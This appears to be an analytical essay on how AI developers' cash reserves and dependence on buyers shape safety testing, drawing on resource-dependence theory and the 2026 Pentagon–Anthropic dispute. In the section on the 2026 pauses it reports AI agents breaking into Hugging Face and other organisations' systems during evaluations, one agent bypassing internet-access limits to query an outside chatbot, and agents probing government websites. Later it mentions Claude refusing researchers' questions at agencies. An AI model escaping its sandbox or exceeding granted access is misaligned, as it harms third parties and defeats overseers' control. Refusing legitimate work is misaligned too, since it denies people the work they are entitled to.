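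The timing of tests is also partly the developer's choice. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators finished their work on GPT-5.5 after many OpenAI staff were already using the model. Meta said its outside tests were complete before broad internal use. Meta's record is weaker overall, but it was more cautious than OpenAI on this point.

### Why revenue is not slack

A company can have large sales and still have nothing left after its commitments. OpenAI has reportedly forecast that its spending will exceed the cash its business brings in by close to $280 billion by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that shortfall would be $56 billion a year, more than the $40 billion run rate that The Business Times reported in August.

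By this measure, OpenAI may have little available slack, because it plans to spend more than it earns. It has potential slack as long as investors keep funding it. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that it was trying to raise at least $30 billion. At $56 billion a year, $30 billion would last a little over six months.

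OpenAI can still afford any safety test with a published price estimate. A $5 million audit would add less than 0.01% to a year's cash burn of $56 billion. Its commitments put more pressure on its schedule than on its testing budget, because a company that needs fast growth to pay its bills may lose far more from a delayed release than it would pay an evaluator.

The developers with the most revenue may therefore not have the most slack. Google DeepMind may have more slack than its own income would provide, because its parent company makes large profits elsewhere, but the parent's managers have to agree to spend those profits on tests.

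### What prompted the pauses of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to a training run in which an agent got around limits on internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools.

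Both decisions followed incidents, which are the most likely cause. Spare resources may have made the decisions easier. A pause in training does not stop sales of existing products, and a company with an annual run rate of $40 billion would take in about $1.5 billion over two weeks. But it would still have to pay for staff and much of its computing during the pause, and its next model would fall behind schedule.

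Buyers' influence is harder to rule out completely. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The government both buys and regulates AI, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to reassure it. But nothing in the reported events suggests that a customer made a pause a condition of purchase.

Anthropic's decisions also followed incidents. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three organisations during badly configured evaluations. At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company also reassigned about 150 engineers to safety work.

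Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers is the clearest case of a developer moving resources, but it is weak evidence of slack. At an assumed cost of $500,000 each, the engineers would cost $75 million a year, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's run rate. The company can easily afford that, but the engineers are probably hard to replace. They would count as recoverable slack only if their old teams could do without them. If Anthropic needed their previous work, it changed its priorities and slowed progress elsewhere.

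Halting the evaluations temporarily reduced the amount of testing, whereas adding staff increased it. Stopping was reasonable because the tests themselves had caused harm. It would still have inconvenienced a buyer waiting for a result, and a purchase condition with a fixed deadline could have discouraged Anthropic from stopping.

These pauses came after both companies had weakened their general promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists them with Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped such commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the four had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

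This retreat was partly due to unwillingness to stop while rivals continued, but ability also mattered. A developer can survive two weeks without training a new model, but an open-ended pause could drive away the investors on whom a company with OpenAI's commitments depends. The summer's events therefore show that rich developers can afford short interruptions after an accident, but not that they could afford, or would choose, a long one.

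A researcher would need a similar incident at a developer with little cash to measure what slack contributed, and no such comparison is available for 2026. Slack was probably not essential if that developer also stopped work, but it would look much more important if the developer carried on because it could not pay its staff during a pause.

### What small and open-weight developers do instead

Some small developers concentrate on protecting their current product. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team had more than ten technical staff, who worked on problems such as stopping users from bypassing the model's restrictions. It also said it rehearsed its emergency procedures and could return to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours. It had not published a safety framework (a company's rules for assessing and limiting serious risks) and had commissioned no outside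 tests before releasing GLM-5.

A team of that size could not do everything that the largest developers do, so limited ability may explain part of the gap, but it does not explain all of it. Z.ai could publish a short account of its existing tests with few resources, yet reviewers found almost nothing to assess in its work on dangerous abilities.

Developers of open-weight models often publish little about safety. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all release such models, and none had published a safety framework by June 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations across the field are adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress is uneven and slower than deployment.

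Open weights make outside testing easier because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and examine it without asking the developer for access. A buyer can run tests on its own servers, and universities may publish results that cost the developer nothing. But these tests usually come after release. Z.ai can replace the version on its own servers within hours, but it cannot change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

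Releasing a model's weights also creates a need for another kind of test, because users can train the model further, which may remove its safeguards or make it better at a dangerous task. Before release, a developer can do this further training itself to estimate the worst that others might achieve. OpenAI did so in biology and cybersecurity for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and published the findings. It did not do so for GPT-5.5, on the grounds that it does not release that model's weights. Z.ai reported a test of this kind in one area, deceptive and autonomous behaviour. This is a good example of relevant work by a smaller developer that is largely not reflected in its grade for risk assessment.

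Companies that build on someone else's model can rely on tests of that base model, which is often sensible. If a base model lacks the chemistry knowledge to help someone make a weapon, a company that adapts it to summarise contracts probably doesn't need to repeat the test. Similarly, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed.

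Tests of a base model's safeguards are less likely to apply to a product built on it. The company may have trained the model on new data, changed its instructions or connected it to a database of private records. A good result for the base model does not show that the finished product will protect those records, so a benefits agency would still need a test of the product it was buying.

This approach also works only if the base model's developer has published an assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. A company that builds on gpt-oss can give its customer OpenAI's findings, but the developers of Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 have published no such assessment. A company that builds on either of those models would have to pay for the missing tests itself, choose another base model, or tell the buyer that the evidence does not exist.

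## How does dependence let a buyer obtain compliance?

Several rich developers skip safety measures that would cost them almost nothing, so money alone does not make a developer test. A buyer that controls something the developer wants can give it a reason to test. That reason is stronger when the developer would lose more by refusing.

Emerson gave no formula for combining the two sources of dependence, the value of what the buyer controls and the lack of alternatives, but subtraction can illustrate their combined effect. Suppose the benefits agency's contract would bring the 40-person developer $400,000 in profit before the cost of the test. If the developer refuses the test, the same staff could do other work that would bring in $100,000 after the expense of finding it. Refusing would therefore cost the developer $300,000, so it should be willing to pay $150,000 for the test.

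Now suppose other agencies start buying similar assistants without asking for a test, and the developer's alternative work is now worth $300,000. The agency's contract is as valuable as before, but refusing the test would cost the developer only $100,000, so it should refuse.

Emerson defined power as the resistance a party can overcome, so the same figures give a rough measure of the agency's power. The agency could obtain anything that cost the developer less than $300,000 in the first case and less than $100,000 in the second.

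Revenue can be a poor guide to dependence. A resource may be a small part of what an organisation uses and still be critical, if the organisation could not function without it (Nienhüser, 2008, *How Well Does It Explain Behavior of Organizations?*). For a defence supplier, permission to handle secret data might bring in no money directly, but losing it could end most of the company's business.

### When an organisation gives in

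Pfeffer and Salancik listed ten conditions that make an organisation more likely to yield to an outside demand. For a developer and a buyer that wants a safety test, they are:

1. The developer knows about the demand.
2. It gets something from the buyer.
3. What it gets is important to its operations.
4. The buyer controls this resource, and the developer cannot get it elsewhere.
5. The developer does not control anything that is equally critical to the buyer.
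6. The buyer can see what the developer does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Complying does not conflict with the demands of others on whom the developer relies.
8. The developer does not control what the buyer asks for.
9. The developer is able to do what the buyer asks.
10. The developer wants to survive.

Much of the list restates Emerson's idea of dependence, but a developer's ability to do what the buyer asks is separate, and slack affects it. A developer with $200,000 in free cash can pay for the $150,000 test, while one with $50,000 and no lender cannot, however badly it needs the contract.

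The condition about conflicting demands matters to any developer with more than one important customer. The benefits agency might want a two-month test before every update, while a hospital that uses the same model wants a security fault fixed by tomorrow. The developer could depend heavily on the agency and still not comply, because it also depends on the hospital. Wry et al. consider such conflicts the theory's most distinctive subject and think later researchers have largely neglected them.

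### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argued that the original theory combined two separate things under the name of interdependence. Power imbalance is the difference between each side's dependence on the other, and mutual dependence is the sum.

The next table applies this to three invented relationships, with each side's dependence scored from 0 to 10.

| Relationship | Supplier's dependence on buyer | Buyer's dependence on supplier | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
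|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer and benefits agency | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Frontier developer and an agency that has built its systems around the model | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Frontier developer and a small town council | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The benefits agency can probably set its own terms. The frontier developer and the agency that relies on its model would have to negotiate, because neither can easily leave. The town council is not at a power disadvantage, but it has little influence over the developer, which might not answer its questionnaire.

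Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. A weaker firm may want to merge with a company that dominates it, but the stronger company has less reason to agree. The study supports measuring the two separately, though merging is very different from complying with a safety demand.

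Too much power can also hurt a buyer. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that the stronger side gets a larger share of the gains from trade, but that the two sides trade less often when the terms seem unfair. They found support for this in the profits of American industries from 1977 to 1992. Suppose each contract creates $100,000 of value. A buyer that takes half of the value from ten contracts gains $500,000, while one that takes 80% from five contracts gains $400,000. By the same reasoning, an agency that imposes very costly tests on dependent suppliers may receive fewer bids.

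### Defence contractors and letters from women

In the best-known test of whether dependence produces compliance, Gerald Salancik (1979) examined how US defence contractors replied to women who asked about jobs. Since the 1960s, the government had required its contractors to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote people from groups that employers had excluded. Positive replies were strongly correlated with a company's dependence on the government.

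The government's share of a company's sales measures only part of that dependence. The company's sales outside defence indicate how well it could manage without the government, and its share of what the government buys in its field indicates how well the government could manage without it. Suppose two firms each make 60% of their sales to the defence department, but one is among twelve makers of boots and the other is the only maker of a submarine part. The theory predicts that the boot maker will reply more obligingly.

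A company's reply to a letter is weak evidence of what it will do next. An encouraging reply takes little effort, so it shows mainly that the company knew what the government wanted and thought it worth appearing willing. It does not prove that the company interviewed the woman, hired her or paid her fairly. A discouraging reply may be more informative, since the company passed up an easy chance to look cooperative.

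Pfeffer and Salancik's other main study has a similar limit. Israeli managers said how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Those whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more. The question was hypothetical, so managers could overstate the amount without losing any profit.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a developer's answer to a buyer's safety questionnaire. If developers that depend on the buyer give fuller answers, the buyer has influenced what they write, but it would need other evidence to know whether it has influenced their testing.

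### Did federal contractors change whom they employed?

Leonard (1984), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, compared changes in employment between 1974 and 1980 at federal contractors' workplaces and at those of other firms. The sample covered more than 68,000 workplaces with over 16 million employees. He allowed for differences in size, growth, industry, region and initial workforce make-up.

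Black men's share of employment rose by 0.82 percentage points more at contractors' workplaces than at others, or about eight extra people in a workforce of 1,000. The gain was larger at workplaces where officials had inspected the contractor's hiring record in a compliance review.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In *Employment and Occupational Advance Under Affirmative Action* (1984), Leonard applied a different statistical model to the same workplaces and estimated the effect at 0.11 points, or about one extra person in 1,000. Reviews appear to have helped white women in the first of the two papers but to have reduced their share of employment in the second. Both papers show gains for Black men and Black women.

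The penalties were weak enough that even a small gain is surprising. Officials completed at least 27,000 reviews between 1973 and 1981, and only 26 led to debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts. Between 1969 and 1976, companies paid about $61 million in back pay under agreements that followed reviews. The average was $185,000 per company, though a few paid far more than most. In other cases, the government obtained only promises, which Leonard concluded from the employment figures were "not empty".

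Leonard's comparison has an important gap for a theory of dependence because it records whether a workplace belonged to a contractor but not how much the company needed the government. A company with 1% of its sales in federal contracts counts the same as one with 90%. Salancik did measure dependence, but his measure of compliance was weak, whereas Leonard's was strong.

Companies that were already hiring more widely might also have been more willing to become contractors. To account for this, *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) followed more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003 and compared each firm with itself before and after it won a contract. Black and Native American workers' shares of employment rose, with much of the increase coming within four years of the contract, and the increase lasted after the firm stopped being a contractor.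 Affirmative action did not raise the shares of Hispanic or Asian workers, and white women's share fell.

The lasting effect on hiring is encouraging for buyers, but it may not carry over to safety testing. People a firm has hired tend to stay and may recommend others, whereas a safety test has to be repeated for each new version of a model. The effect might still last through the testing equipment and staff, if the developer keeps them.

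Kurtulus also found that the gains came fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s. During the Reagan administration, the office that policed contractors lost staff and funding and rarely imposed sanctions. The slowdown fits the idea that a buyer's power brings compliance only when the buyer uses it, though firms may also have made the easiest changes first.

Beckman and Phillips's *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion* comes closest to measuring both dependence and a real outcome. It found that elite US law firms promoted more women to partner when their corporate clients had women as chief executive, head lawyer or board director. The effect was stronger at law firms with few clients, as Emerson's theory predicts. But the results also supported another explanation, that people prefer to work with others like themselves, and the clients may never have made a formal demand. A safety test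 in a tender is a more explicit demand and costs the supplier more directly.

### How well supported is the theory?

Nienhüser reviewed research on the theory and judged it well confirmed overall. One study he describes found that companies could better resist demands from parties that needed what the companies supplied. Another found that farm machinery dealers behaved less opportunistically towards manufacturers they depended on.

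Much of the remaining research is about how organisations escape dependence, not whether they comply with demands. Drees and Heugens (2013), in *Resource Dependence Theory: A Meta-Analysis*, combined earlier studies of arrangements between organisations, such as alliances and mergers. They note that many studies found that dependence leads firms to form these arrangements, but that others found no significant link or the opposite of what they expected. A government buyer could not use even a strong result here to estimate how many suppliers will pay for a test.

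Davis and Cobb criticise some of the early evidence on mergers and shared directors for comparing whole industries, because a pattern among industries may not hold for the companies in them. For example, the early figures appeared to show competitors sharing directors, although US law had banned this since 1914. This was probably because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug companies with paint makers.

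Wry et al. examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011. The vast majority cited it as a general reference to power or the environment and did not use the theory in detail, so the number of citations should not be taken as the number of tests. Pfeffer himself had complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. These criticisms concern how scholars use the theory, and Wry et al. also report that studies which did test its predictions largely supported them.

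The theory has a more serious weakness for predicting developers' behaviour. Nienhüser points out that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways to react to a demand but do not say systematically when an organisation will comply and when it will try to avoid the demand. An organisation's slack can help predict which it will do.

### Why symbolic compliance can be tempting

A supplier can avoid a demand without openly refusing it. Pfeffer and Salancik describe methods that include creating the illusion of having met the demand, controlling what the buyer learns, and influencing how the buyer measures success. An AI developer might publish a long account of its testing process, choose the benchmarks on which its model does well, or give the evaluator too little access to find much.

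Some organisations do comply, but in the way that burdens them least. *Organizational Response to Environmental Pressures* (1979) predicted that organisations would hire more women and minorities but put them in the jobs where this was least burdensome. Four studies of federal contractors between 1966 and 1973 similarly found that Black men gained jobs, but mostly unskilled ones.

In Leonard's results for 1974 to 1980, by contrast, Black men's share of skilled craft and white-collar jobs also rose faster at contractors. He suggests that tougher enforcement may have made minimal compliance less acceptable, and that a larger supply of highly educated Black workers may have made fuller compliance easier. An AI buyer might likewise get better tests by inspecting them more closely and by helping more evaluators enter the market.

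The risk of discovery also affects the choice. Suppose the small developer could produce convincing documents for $10,000 instead of paying $150,000 for the test. If the agency finds out, the developer loses the contract, which is worth $300,000 more than its other work. On money alone, faking is cheaper than testing if:

*cost of documents + chance of discovery × loss if discovered < cost of the test*

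With these figures, faking is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below about 47%. At a 30% chance, for example, faking costs $10,000 plus an expected loss of $90,000, for a total of $100,000.

A developer that cannot pay for the test is much more tempted to fake it. It can only do that or leave, and leaving costs the full $300,000, so faking would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were below about 97%.

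A fine of $1.1 million on top of the lost contract would lower these limits to 10% for the developer that can pay and about 21% for the one that cannot. But a company with $200,000 in the bank cannot pay that much, so a larger fine may have little further effect. The agency would do better to make faking harder, for instance by choosing the evaluator and receiving the results directly.

This calculation leaves out the honesty that restrains many managers and the fear of a damaged reputation. It would also have predicted much less change among federal contractors than occurred, because they seldom lost their contracts. Kurtulus cites survey evidence that contractors feared lawsuits and debarment even without a review. A small chance of losing all government business may worry managers more than the average loss suggests.

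### Dependence and slack together

Combining the two ideas gives four situations. For each one, the grid shows the most likely response to a demand for a costly test. These responses are predictions from the theory, and no study has tested them on AI developers.

| | High slack | Low slack |
|---|---|---|
| High dependence on the buyer | Full compliance | Symbolic compliance if the buyer checks only documents, otherwise bargaining for time or money |
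| Low dependence on the buyer | Bargaining over the terms, or refusal | Exit |

A developer with high dependence and high slack has both a reason and the means to comply. One example would be a well-funded company that sells mainly to defence agencies. Faking compliance would put its main source of income at risk to save money it can afford to spend.

When a developer depends heavily on the buyer but has little slack, it is under strong pressure to comply and cannot do what the buyer wants. The 40-person developer is in this position if its $200,000 is already committed. It may ask for a later deadline, a partial test or payment in advance. If the agency refuses and accepts any tidy set of documents, it encourages symbolic compliance. If the agency checks carefully and offers no help, the developer will probably leave, even though it needed the contract more than any other bidder.

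A frontier developer dealing with a small buyer depends little on that buyer and has high slack. It might send the results it already has and decline to do more. It is also well placed to ask for changes to the test, because it can walk away if the talks fail.

A start-up that sells mostly to consumers and has little cash would not bid. The agency may never learn that the start-up considered the tender.

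Three other factors can change a developer's response. The more the buyer needs the developer, the more likely bargaining becomes in every part of the grid. The response can also depend on whether the test is a minimum requirement or only earns points, and on what the test costs, since a company with too little slack for an audit may easily afford an automated benchmark.

Slack can also weaken the buyer's influence. Nienhüser notes that a large reserve of resources reduces an organisation's dependence on others, so more slack could first increase compliance and then reduce it. For example, a developer with $50,000 cannot buy the $150,000 test, while one with $200,000 can buy it and still needs the contract. A developer with $20 million can refuse the test because it can do without the contract for years.

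But even the developer with $20 million in reserve would lose $300,000 by refusing a $150,000 test, so it needs a reason to refuse. A demand might conflict with its policies, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model's use. Or the developer might refuse even a cheap test to avoid setting a precedent. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, an organisation that gives in once invites further demands, because others take its compliance as a sign that pressure works.

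The same financial reserve can thus make one developer the most reliable supplier of safety tests and another the hardest to influence. To tell which kind of developer it is dealing with, a buyer should look at the developer's other customers as well as its reserve.

### How suppliers reduce their dependence

One way to cope with a stronger partner is to make its demands less painful to meet, which Emerson called cost reduction. Automated testing tools do this for a developer, but they don't change the buyer's power. Once a test becomes cheap, the buyer can demand something more expensive.

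The other way is to change the balance of power itself. Emerson identified four methods, which a developer could use as follows:

- *Want the contract less.* The developer could decide that government work is not worth the trouble and concentrate on companies.
- *Find other customers.* If the benefits agency's share of its sales falls from half to a tenth, the agency's demands lose much of their force.
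- *Make the buyer want the relationship more.* The developer could train the agency's staff or adapt its product to the agency's work.
- *Leave the buyer with fewer alternatives.* Suppliers could bargain as a group, as workers do in a trade union, although competition law limits what companies may agree among themselves.

New customers reduce a developer's dependence only if they do not ask for the same test. If every government agency wants the test, a developer that sells to ten of them depends less on any one agency but more on having the test result.

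Becoming hard to replace is probably the most effective way for a frontier developer to weaken a buyer's leverage. Once an agency has connected a model to its records and rewritten its procedures around it, changing supplier could take months. This weakens the agency's position on later tests more than on the first, so a buyer should settle its right to repeat tests before it signs. The GSA clause's rules on moving data to another supplier also help protect the agency's position by keeping its alternatives open.

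Lobbying, by contrast, can remove the demand without changing how much the supplier needs the buyer. Davis and Cobb describe a large national real estate company based in Michigan that faced an unwanted takeover bid from an out-of-state rival and persuaded Michigan's legislature to pass a law that prevented the takeover. They suggest that size helps an organisation call on the government in this way. A small AI developer can lobby through a trade association, as ACT's members did over the GSA clause.

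Davis and Cobb order the remaining options by how much freedom a firm gives up. A firm gives up little by joining an association, more by forming an alliance with the buyer or a large partner, and still more by giving one of them a seat on its board. It gives up the most in a merger. A small developer that sells itself to a frontier developer gains the money for tests but loses its independence, and the agency then has one fewer bidder.

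Buyers can respond when their suppliers merge. Rogan and Greve (2013), in *Resource dependence dynamics*, studied mergers between organisations that serve the same client. They predicted that clients would withdraw from the relationship, and that their response would depend on their alternatives and on the relationship's value and history. An agency with several adequate AI suppliers could therefore respond to a merger by moving its business to another supplier. If the merged company has the only model that can do the work, the agency may have to accept less testing than it wanted.

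## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about dependence?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, whose main contract with the company was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's annual sales. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and it also threatened the company's sales to defence contractors. The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's models, not about safety evaluations, so it is only indirect evidence of how developers respond when buyers demand tests. It is still useful because the court papers set out both sides' reasons and some of the money at stake.

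### The contract and the demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force.

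In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He later wrote publicly of "every LAWFUL purpose". Under each version, the only limits on use would be legal ones, rather than limits set by the supplier.

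Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which its chief executive publicly refused to drop on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He also wrote that the law on surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude so far.

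The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company deciding how the military operates. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic denied wanting a say in operations and had proposed contract wording stating that it had none.

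The Pentagon had a reasonable case even if Anthropic's intentions were good. A commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know beforehand that it will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. On the other side, a model that fails in an autonomous weapon could kill people, and its developer may know more than the buyer about how it fails.

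### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, pointing out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

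On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced his own ban a little over an hour later. On 3 March, he made two formal designations under different laws, and Anthropic received the letters about them the next day.

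The four measures differed greatly in how much of Anthropic's business they threatened:

| Measure | Business it threatened | Result in court by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All use by federal agencies | A district court blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | All dealings between Anthropic and any company that does business with the military | The government's lawyer said in March that it had no legal effect, and the district court ruled against it in August |
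| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | Use in the Pentagon's sensitive information systems, including by subcontractors | The district court ruled against it in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, 3 March | Use in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

### Why the courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the first three measures. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it.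 She also found that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

Anthropic lost the other case, in Washington, D.C. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

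The two laws define the risk differently, which explains much of the disagreement. Section 4713 covers acts by "any person", and the majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without meaning harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had considered a 2025 incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used the ordinary commercial version, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The dissenting appeals judge thought that § 4713, like the other law, required malicious intent.

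The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court concluded that they acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. If the appeals court is right, the case is a fairly clear example of a buyer pressuring a supplier that rejected its terms. If Judge Lin is right, much of the pressure was political retaliation, which the theory of dependence was not designed to predict.

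On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* on 18 November that the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation remains in force.

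### How much did Anthropic depend on the Pentagon?

The direct answer is very little. Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion in February 2026, so the contract's share of its sales was at most:

*($200 million ÷ 2 years) ÷ $14 billion a year = 0.7%*

The $200 million is a ceiling, so the true share may have been lower. The share also depends on when the run rate is measured. By the end of July, Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, which would make the same contract about 0.15% of sales. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to the company's share prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. However, Anthropic issued the prospectus after several agencies had stopped using its products.

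Anthropic's dependence looks somewhat larger when expected sales are included. Before 2026 began, the company expected its annual public-sector revenue to reach several hundred million dollars that year, and it later forecast billions over five years. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, that is 2% to 4% of the February run rate. A company can survive losing that much, so by this measure the theory correctly predicts that Anthropic could refuse.

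But Anthropic risked losing more than the contract when it refused. Hegseth had told its leaders two days earlier that he would also target its business with other agencies and the Pentagon's partners, which raised the cost of refusing far above $100 million a year. The contract's small share of revenue made refusal easier, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic refused despite the larger threat. Perhaps it expected the courts to block the broadest measures, or perhaps it would have accepted a large loss to keep the two restrictions.

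### How a ban can reach other customers

A supply-chain designation increases a developer's dependence on the government because many of its private customers are government contractors. An aircraft manufacturer might use Claude to write software for airlines and also sell parts to the air force. If it had to choose between Claude and its military sales, it would probably drop Claude, even if it was satisfied with the product.

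The revenue at risk is therefore:

*direct government sales + sales to government contractors × share of those sales that would stop*

Suppose a fifth (an invented share) of Anthropic's $14 billion in annual sales, or $2.8 billion, came from companies with defence contracts. Hegseth's announcement would have made each of them choose between Anthropic and the military. If companies responsible for half of those sales chose the military, Anthropic would lose $1.4 billion a year, 14 times the annual value of its own Pentagon contract.

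The formal designations were much narrower. The government's lawyer told Judge Lin that the Pentagon would not drop contractors for using Claude in unrelated work. He also agreed that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Anthropic's coding tool, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If 5% of the contractors' spending on Claude went on work that the designations covered, Anthropic would lose at most $140 million of that spending.

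Customers began to react before these limits were clear. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon. Anthropic also reported that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled and that some customers had cancelled contracts. These figures come from statements Anthropic gave the court to win an injunction, so it had reason to emphasise the damage. They still show how a buyer can affect sales it has no legal power to stop, because other customers would rather avoid the risk than wait for a court ruling.

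The threat continued after the September ruling. According to Mondaq's account, the Pentagon had asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, although contractors have no duty to remove them until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor with little use for Claude, that may be cheaper than working out which uses the designation covers.

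Anthropic's run rate more than quadrupled between February and July despite the dispute. Judge Lin had blocked the broadest parts of the original ban within a month, so this growth does not show that the ban would have been harmless.

### The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic

The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. DW reports that before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

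The theory predicts that two parties who need each other will bargain, and the Pentagon and Anthropic did exchange draft contract wording for about three months. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by switching to one of them, and the six-month phase-out gave it time to do so.

### What did OpenAI, Google and xAI do?

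OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, notes that OpenAI later described the announcement of the deal as confusing. He does not give the deal's terms, which matter a great deal for interpreting the case. If OpenAI accepted all lawful uses without exceptions, it gave the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused. If it kept limits similar to Anthropic's, the Pentagon probably objected more to Anthropic than to the limits.

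The size of the contract cannot explain why the two companies acted differently. A contract worth $100 million a year would be 0.25% of the $40 billion run rate that OpenAI had passed by August, so OpenAI could have afforded to turn it down at least as easily as Anthropic could.

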